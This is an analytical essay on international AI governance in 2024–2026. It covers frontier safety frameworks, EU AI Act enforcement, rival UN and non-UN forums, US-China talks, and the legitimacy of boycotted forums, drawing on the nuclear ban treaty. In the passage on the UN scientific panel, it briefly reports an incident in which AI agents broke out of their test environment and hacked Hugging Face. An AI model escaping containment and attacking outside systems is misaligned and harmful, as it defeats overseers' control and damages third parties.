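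The simplest test is whether a framework exists. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All three Chinese signatories were among them, and had missed the deadline by at least ten months. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

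The summit did not prompt all twelve policies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it opened. The other nine companies published later, several within days of the Paris deadline, so the promise probably sped them up.

Twelve companies have safety frameworks, but the frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices of its competitors would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve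 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But vagueness is itself a failing in documents meant to let outsiders check on the companies, and most of these documents use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied conduct more directly, though for an earlier set of pledges. They split the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and checked these against what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained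 model, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The result is troubling mainly because outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept this promise.

### Crossing between the American and Chinese camps

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. It found them strongly similar to the Seoul text. Both include testing for severe threats and greater transparency. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul list therefore does not show that it rejected the content. It may have preferred to make its promises within its own government's circle, where foreign trackers would not grade it.

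Tesla, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part in the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. xAI was reportedly the only leading American AI lab to send staff to speak there. The conference is partly a trade fair, and OpenAI and Anthropic had little to sell at it because they do not offer their models in China, so their absence is weak evidence of a boycott. Tesla makes cars in Shanghai and had commercial reasons to attend, whatever it thought of Chinese proposals on AI governance.

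| Pledge | Signatories | If a company refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, 11 of them American and three Chinese | It owes nothing |
| Chinese safety commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | It owes nothing under the pledge, though Chinese law still applies |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | It must meet the same legal duties in another way |
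| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Leading global developers and Indian firms | It owes nothing |

### A code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

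These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that describes how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

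Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. The Commission is right that the code cannot legally add to the Act, but Meta also has a point, because a company that signs accepts one detailed reading of the Act and gives up room to argue for a looser one.

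Meta was still bound by the law after refusing the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that stays out must report what it has done to comply and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code thus remains a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is too strong, since Meta declined and a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the Commission plainly made refusal more burdensome.

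For the law's first year the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, mostly relied on talks with companies, according to CADE. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some of the most advanced developers were asked how they guard their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine,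 whereas the Seoul commitments provided no way to act against the six companies that published no framework.

The EU's power over AI companies is limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is tiny compared with the companies it supervises. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld models that handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but a recall works best on a model that runs on its maker's own servers, because no one can collect copies that users have already downloaded.

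That gap matters most for the Chinese developers, many of which let anyone download their models. Huxiu reports that European companies are adopting these models to save money and avoid depending on the United States, and that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its software. It also reports that joining the EU's codes could bring the developers into conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad, while staying out raises their costs in Europe and leaves them without a say in the rules.

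### Does a forum need the companies for their knowledge?

The argument for inviting companies is that officials cannot write workable rules about systems they have never examined, and cannot secure a model or install a safeguard themselves. The chemical weapons talks support this. Manufacturers helped governments work out how inspectors could check a plant without exposing trade secrets, and negotiators learned what was practical from trial inspections at working plants.

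The AI summits are weaker evidence for this, because companies that attended did not always share what they knew. At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Britain had no legal power to enforce the companies' public promise.

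The European Commission has got further by asking questions that companies must answer, whether or not they have a vote in Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

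Legal power does not guarantee good answers, though. Uuk describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, companies will keep the advantage of knowing more than the regulator, whether or not they take part.

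### Capture and publicity

Capture means that a body meant to govern an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. Its clearest sign in AI is that companies supply the definitions others rely on. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly determine what "frontier" and "compliance" mean. They also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they are not required to disclose these as decisions.

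Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if all of them lower their standards together, none appears to have lowered its own. They also found that some companies have weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The fines give companies some reason to keep their pledges, but also a reason to promise little.

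The evidence from the EU code is mixed. Campaigners who track lobbying in Brussels complained that model developers had separate workshops with the experts who drafted it. But if the companies had captured the text, Meta would have had less reason to refuse to sign it, and the US government less reason to protest. Meta did sign the EU's later code on labelling AI-generated content, along with about 190 other organisations. It seems to judge each code by the burden it would impose, as one would expect of a technology holder.

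The New Delhi summit fits the complaint about publicity better. Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta posed for a group photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Daily Excelsior's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments’*. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket joined these companies in the pledges on usage data and testing in more languages. Better testing in Indian languages would help hundreds of millions of people. But the pledges are much less demanding than the ones made in Seoul, and they leave out severe risks.

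Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company look active when it has changed nothing. But even a weak pledge gives outsiders something to check. Researchers could show how thin Cohere's published framework was, but they had no comparable document from DeepSeek to score. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report after six months on what they have done about each promise, which would make such checks easier. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind safety claims. Companies could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them.

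## How do the United States and China choose between forums on AI?

The Trump administration rejects any role for the United Nations in governing AI. It prefers small groups that it leads, or direct talks with Beijing. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but it has also started its own organisation in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. With that lead, the United States has more to lose from common rules than China does. It can also offer more in private bargains, because other governments want its chips and models.

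### The rival venues

Apart from the AI summit series, governments can discuss civilian AI in at least seven places.

| Venue | Who belongs | United States | China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Voted against appointing them | Voted in favour | Assess research, without recommending policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, companies and campaign groups | Took part at a low level | Took part and supports it | Exchange views |
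| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding signatories | Outside | Founder and host | Cooperate on infrastructure and skills |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | Founder | Outside | Coordinate supply chains |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Member | Outside | Issue political declarations |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Member | Member | Issue political declarations by consensus |
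| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that sign | Signed in 2024 | Outside | Bind those that ratify |

The two UN bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that governments adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States could have called for a vote but did not. Governments kept military uses of AI out of the Dialogue.

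Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an infrastructure and training initiative for developing countries, and notes that no major Western democracy has signed. WAICO operates outside the UN, alongside the UN's own work, which conflicts slightly with the Chinese government's wish for the UN to come first.

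Pax Silica began in December 2025, when the US State Department brought allies together to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours economic growth over new rules. Tanner and colleagues describe a later grant programme, with awards of $1 million to $50 million, for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

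Pax Silica is closer to industrial policy than to rule-making, but it could put the same pressure on outsiders as the trade pacts in Gruber's theory, because a country outside the alliance might lose access to chips. The strength of that pressure depends on how Washington uses its export licences, because the declaration is not binding.

The G7 does less rule-writing than it did in 2023, when it drew up its code of conduct for AI developers. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the process behind the 2023 code.

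The G20 is the only one of the small groups that includes both the United States and China, but US attendance is unreliable. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 over a dispute with the South African government, and the other members adopted a declaration without it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only binding treaty on the list. The Biden administration signed it in 2024, after negotiators had let each government decide how to apply the treaty to private companies and had exempted national security. China took no part in the talks.

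### From an empty seat to a junior one

The day before the Global Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States was absent from the launch, according to CSIS, although Microsoft and Meta spoke there. Meta's representative urged other countries to follow the US government's AI plan. Since Kratsios had already explained the objection, the absence looks much like a boycott.

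In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but the American delegate asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that it supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

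The allies' votes for the scientific panel are the most striking part of the result, because in 2016 Washington had persuaded nearly all its NATO partners to vote against talks on a nuclear ban. The contrast suggests that allies see little danger in the panel. It does not show that American influence has collapsed, since an ally risks far less by voting for the panel than by voting against the weapons that protect it. At the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to its inspection unit without a vote, so the United States had not given up on the UN in general.

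The United States attended the first full session of the Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues say it took part at "the working level" and report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The Christian Science Monitor published a less flattering account on 9 July, which the Chinese news site Guancha summarised the next day. According to that summary, Washington sent a single Commerce Department official of assistant-secretary rank, the UN's list of featured guests included no senior American, and a White House official spoke at a session the following day.

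The two accounts are compatible if that official was Strickland. Guancha is a nationalist outlet with a reason to pick out details that embarrass Washington, but the American account matches it on the main point. More than 60 governments sent ministers. The United States, which has most of the technology, sent more than it had to the launch, but only officials who could not have committed it to anything.

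The United States has also been less hostile to technical work. During the same week, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, announced a working group on standards for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. An ITU official said the American government had approved the group's creation but had not joined it.

President Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He compared people who warn about AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. He also said that the United States would watch AI closely through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

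A day later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. Kratsios attended and told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has a veto in the Council, so it could speak there without risk of being outvoted.

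### The American case against the UN

American officials have given several reasons, and they are fairly consistent. In the February debate the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Officials also argue that international control would slow the technology down. In New Delhi the same month Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

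The administration also distrusts the people who would write the rules. According to a CSIS summary, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticises "burdensome regulations", cultural agendas at odds with American values, and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. Kratsios described worry about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The administration instead wants to export American chips, models and standards until they become the world's default, so that other countries adopt American rules by buying American products.

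Trump objects to oversight by other governments, not to all oversight. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release.

The complaint about overreach looks exaggerated, because the panel makes no policy recommendations and the Dialogue cannot make decisions. But Kratsios's warning about drift is more reasonable than it may sound. On autonomous weapons, the Assembly's majority moved from requesting a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026, so a government that wants to avoid a treaty has some reason to object at the first meeting. However, the objections have stopped nothing so far, and the panel's first report appeared on schedule.

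### China's preference for the UN

China has argued since at least 2025 that every country should have a seat, so that AI governance does not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In the Security Council that September, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes to mean American export controls on chips. China's action plan, published three days after the American one, made the UN the main forum.

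At the Geneva Dialogue, the Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, repeated that the UN should be the main channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) quotes his definition of digital sovereignty, under which countries may choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That is an appeal to governments that feel American pressure not to buy from China. Guancha's summary describes a high-level Chinese presence throughout the week. Ten days later, Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference where governments signed the WAICO agreement, so China's most senior leader appeared at the venue China controls.

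Supporting the UN has required little of China so far, because the majority in the General Assembly also wants more access to computing power and skills, and nobody has yet asked China to give anything up. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) cautiously describes China as not opposing international oversight within the UN framework.

China defends a universal forum for civilian AI but avoids committing itself when the UN discusses autonomous weapons. It abstained on the first three General Assembly resolutions on these weapons and proposed a very narrow definition of them in the CCW. The simplest explanation is that most developing countries direct their demands on civilian AI at whoever controls the chips, mainly the United States, while on autonomous weapons they are asking for limits on what large armies, including China's, may build.

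China's position can be read more kindly, since the CCW is also a multilateral forum open to every state and China has taken part in its talks throughout. China could say that it wants the countries concerned to settle security questions by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* points out that the Security Council discussed military AI in September 2025 while the General Assembly's meeting left it out, so other governments also discuss military AI separately.

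A UN request that required China to give something up would better test its support. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres said that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks. China's support would mean much more if it began reporting failures in its own models to a UN body. Beijing might instead be becoming less willing to share, since Asia Society mentions public reports that China was considering restricting exports of its advanced models, even as Xi called AI a public good.

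### What the Global Dialogue produced

Attendance figures for Geneva differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the organisers' figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

Neither source explains how it counted attendance. The EU's article describes a week in which three large events overlapped, so its totals may include people who came mainly for the other events, or who came from countries that sent no official delegation. The figure of 163 is a better measure of government attendance because it counts delegations. All 193 UN members could attend the Dialogue, which is what descriptions of it as a meeting of all 193 refer to, but at least 30 did not attend, by the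 organisers' count.

The meeting ended without a negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in their own names. The summary lists calls for more computing power and training in developing countries, protection of children and human rights, and sharing of knowledge. Participants in a later discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the talks had been abstract, though several saw the result as a partial success.

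The Assembly had set the Dialogue up as an exchange of views, so the American attitude did not cause this thinness. The United States could not have turned it into a negotiation by sending a cabinet secretary. CSIS predicted in 2025 that Washington's rejection would greatly reduce the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. The clearest loss was probably information, because the other delegations could not question anyone with authority in the government that has the most power over the leading laboratories.

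During the preparations, more than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The dispute between Washington and the UN over whether to regulate AI thus draws attention away from another, between governments that fear missing out on the technology and experts who fear what it might do.

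The scientific panel has had more effect than the Dialogue. Its members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates, presented a preliminary report in time for Geneva. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. In September the panel published a shorter brief on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Guterres had the brief when he addressed the Assembly, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were on the speakers' list for the Security Council meeting the next day. The panel could study the incident without American approval because it was already public. It would have much more trouble with incidents that only the companies or their government know about.

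The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has authority for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. The United States cannot veto an extension in the Assembly, and the 117 to 2 vote suggests that one would pass easily.

### Talking in pairs

The United States has been far more willing to discuss AI risks with China alone than in larger forums. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks stalled, but after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the two governments planned a new dialogue on AI risks.

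In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised keeping the two countries' AI dialogue modest. They wanted delegations of senior officials and experts to exchange technical practice on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, leaving out export controls and access to American models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The first such dialogue under Trump had taken place by 24 September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

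Xi's visit to Washington that week also produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies. Two days before the dialogue was reported, Trump had told the General Assembly that AI alarmists were wrong, while his government was arranging a way to handle such emergencies. The United States planned to have a cabinet member meet the Chinese but had sent an adviser to meet 163 delegations, which suggests that it gave the talks with China more weight.

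The strengths of bilateral talks are that neither country can be outvoted and that the two together account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures. But an incident hotline does not limit what either side builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let leaders talk in a crisis while both arsenals kept growing.

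Other governments have also noticed that they are excluded from the channel between the United States and China. In an opinion column, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concludes that neither power intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation". She may be dismissing the channel too early, since it was only days old. An emergency call between the two countries could still protect others, though they would have no way of knowing what was said.

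### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use the G20, to which the United States and China already belong. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told business leaders in New York that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and would make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November he named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

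The plan has a precedent in the G20, which welcomed non-binding AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, with both American and Chinese support. The group is small enough for real bargaining, and it includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which the G7 and the bilateral talks leave out.

The compact will be difficult to agree on because the G20 works by consensus, and the New Delhi declaration that both powers signed left out risk and global governance. Nearly any government could accept phrases such as human oversight and beneficial use. Independent checks would be much harder to accept, because American and Chinese developers would have to open their models to outsiders. If the final compact keeps that provision and both powers endorse it, Britain will have achieved what no AI summit has. Washington could also stay away, as it did in Johannesburg, leaving the others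 to decide whether to go ahead.

### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have no company capable of building the most advanced models, and they have more to fear from being left out than the United States and China do. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in those two countries. In the February debate Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, called for a fair part in shaping the rules and regretted the request for a vote.

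These governments want different things. CSIS found that many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to influence who sat on the scientific panel, while Western governments preferred independent experts. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he favored cooperation. President Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of the big technology companies.

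For many countries, the practical question is whose technology to buy. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Pax Silica has drawn in dozens of countries that want to depend less on China, while others, including Singapore, seem less worried about Chinese systems. It also reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented in Geneva. Ministers who could not meet senior American officials there could still meet American salespeople, and some delegations may have come only for that.

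American influence may be slipping in smaller ways too. Linda Bonyo, who founded a legal organisation in Kenya, said in the Christian Science Monitor's report that she used to hold online meetings in the East African afternoon so that Americans could join, but now holds them in the morning, when it is easier for the Chinese to attend. One organiser's schedule is weak evidence of a general shift, but Washington would find this kind of loss hard to notice from outside.

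In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the research group Digital Futures Lab call the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. That seems right for countries with no seat in the G7 or the G20 and no place on the incident line. They can join WAICO or Pax Silica, but only on terms that Beijing or Washington has largely set. In the Dialogue they have the same standing as every other country, but it cannot yet give them the computing power they went there to ask for.

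## Does a forum lose legitimacy when the powers are absent?

A boycotted forum keeps its right to make rules for the states that accept them. But the boycott limits what those rules can achieve, because a treaty cannot bind absent states and is unlikely to become general law without them. Public opinion of a forum is a separate matter and seems to depend a good deal on who criticises it.

### Consent, knowledge and exposure

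People who think a forum needs the major powers to be legitimate often appeal to consent. States are formally equal and have no government above them, so on this view a state has only the duties it has accepted. That principle protects a boycotter from obligations it never agreed to, but it doesn't let the boycotter decide what other states promise each other. The 122 governments that adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 claimed to bind only the states that joined it.

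A government needs nobody's permission to condemn another state's nuclear weapons, and putting the condemnation in a treaty does not bind states that have not joined. A defender of the nuclear powers could object that the ban still burdens outsiders, since its supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons everywhere, but stigma is a form of condemnation, not a legal obligation.

The argument from competence is that people who build and operate a technology know things that rule-makers need. That is a good reason to hear them, and perhaps to give them a large part in the drafting, but a poor reason to give them a veto, because knowing how a warhead works does not settle whether anyone should have one. The delegates who negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 could have used a nuclear power's help with their plan for dismantling arsenals, but they did not need that help to prohibit possession.

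Judging legitimacy by who is affected, by contrast, gives weight to the people who would suffer if someone used the weapon. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, many of them in countries outside the conflict. In 2016 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, accepted that the Marshall Islands, as a former US nuclear test site, had special reasons for concern about disarmament, though it dismissed the country's case against Britain on other grounds.

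But the powers and their allies are affected too. If the ban weakened deterrence, as its opponents fear, Estonians and South Koreans would bear much of the risk. The principle of affectedness gives nearly everyone a claim, but some claims are stronger than others, and one vote per state does not reflect this. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that the philosopher Thomas Christiano's principles imply that equal votes produce illegitimate law when stakes are unequal. Lefkowitz argues that a system based on state consent handles this problem better because each state may decide for itself whether to enter an agreement.

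### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The most developed attempt to combine these claims is Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject state consent as the test of legitimacy, arguing that many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's agreement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Universal consent is usually defended as a way to protect weak states from strong ones. They reply that weak states are the majority in multilateral bodies and have more to fear from what strong states do outside them.

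Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democracies that respect rights than to that of other states. They presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of these democracies, but they do not require all of them to agree. For example, a democracy waging an unjust war could hardly discredit a body created to restrain such wars by opposing it.

The nuclear ban is a hard case because democracies are on both sides. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Mexico and South Africa have joined it, but most of the 35 states that voted against opening the talks were also democracies. The ban's supporters could say that opposition from states that practise nuclear deterrence counts for little, because the treaty exists to restrain that conduct. But this assumes that deterrence should be restrained, which is what the two sides dispute. In the example of the unjust war, everyone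 already agrees that the war is unjust.

The rest of the standard concerns what an institution does. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and must act roughly in line with its stated procedures and goals. It must also publish enough information, and justify itself well enough, for outsiders to challenge its aims. Buchanan and Keohane treat the substantive tests as matters of degree, so an institution that does badly on one may still have a reasonable claim to support.

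The absence of a nuclear-armed state mainly affects the test of benefit, and the result depends on what the nuclear ban is for. The ban has so far done nothing to eliminate warheads. It has done something to stigmatise the weapons and help victims of testing, though less than it would with the countries that carried out the tests. The ban does well on openness, since non-members and campaign groups attend its meetings. The standard suits summits less well, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which attach consequences to breaking their rules. A summit that issues a voluntary text hardly claims a right to rule.

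### Can a boycotter cite its own absence?

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, was free to attend the negotiations on the nuclear ban but did not. The day after the conference adopted the treaty, the government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons* denied that it could develop customary law binding on Britain or other outsiders, and added: "Importantly, states possessing nuclear weapons have not taken part in the negotiations."

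The remark is weak as a complaint about fairness, because a government that turns down a seat cannot reasonably object that nobody heard it. If that objection were valid, any holder could disqualify any forum by refusing to attend, and would have a veto even where the rules gave it none. The remark is still sound as a prediction. The warheads remain outside the treaty whoever is to blame, and a boycotter may point that out as fairly as anyone else.

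A boycotter has a better case if the terms of the invitation made attendance pointless. The General Assembly called the 2017 conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, so a government that believed in deterrence had little chance to argue against one there. The landmine talks were more restrictive, since governments had to endorse a total ban before taking part. But the five recognised nuclear powers had earlier chances to argue about whether to ban nuclear weapons, in Oslo in 2013 and in the 2016 working group, and stayed away from both. The Netherlands also attended the 2017 talks and voted against the treaty, which shows that a sceptic could take part without endorsing the result.

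The NPT also obliges the five recognised powers to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Rietiker (2017), in *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or “Much Ado About Nothing?”*, asks whether their complete absence from the talks ran counter to that duty, and leaves the question for further analysis. Britain would reply that the duty is not tied to a particular forum and that it prefers gradual steps agreed by consensus. That is a respectable position, but consensus also ensures that Britain cannot be outvoted.

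Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car, so the buyer may fairly suspect the worst. Similarly, if a state that holds a technology keeps back what it knows and then calls the resulting rules uninformed, other states have some reason to discount its criticism.

### How a treaty might bind states outside it

Treaties bind only the states that join them, but customary law normally binds every state. It consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A treaty rule can become custom if enough states outside the treaty come to treat it as law.

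The leading case is a 1960s dispute in which Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed with West Germany about how to divide the seabed of the North Sea. A 1958 convention favoured lines at equal distance from each coast. West Germany had not ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law. The International Court of Justice (1969) rejected the argument. Its reasoning gives four conditions for a treaty rule to become customary law, and these can be applied to the nuclear ban.

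| Condition | The 1958 seabed rule | The nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| The rule could serve as a general rule of law | Doubtful: it came second to agreement between neighbours, had unclear exceptions and allowed reservations | Stronger: it applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations |
| Many states have joined, including those "specially affected" | A respectable number, but too few | 75 parties, none with nuclear weapons |
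| Practice is extensive and virtually uniform | About fifteen boundaries, and over half the states involved were or soon became parties | Nine states keep the weapons and others rely on them |
| States act from a sense of legal duty | No evidence | Parties accept a duty; the nuclear powers deny one |

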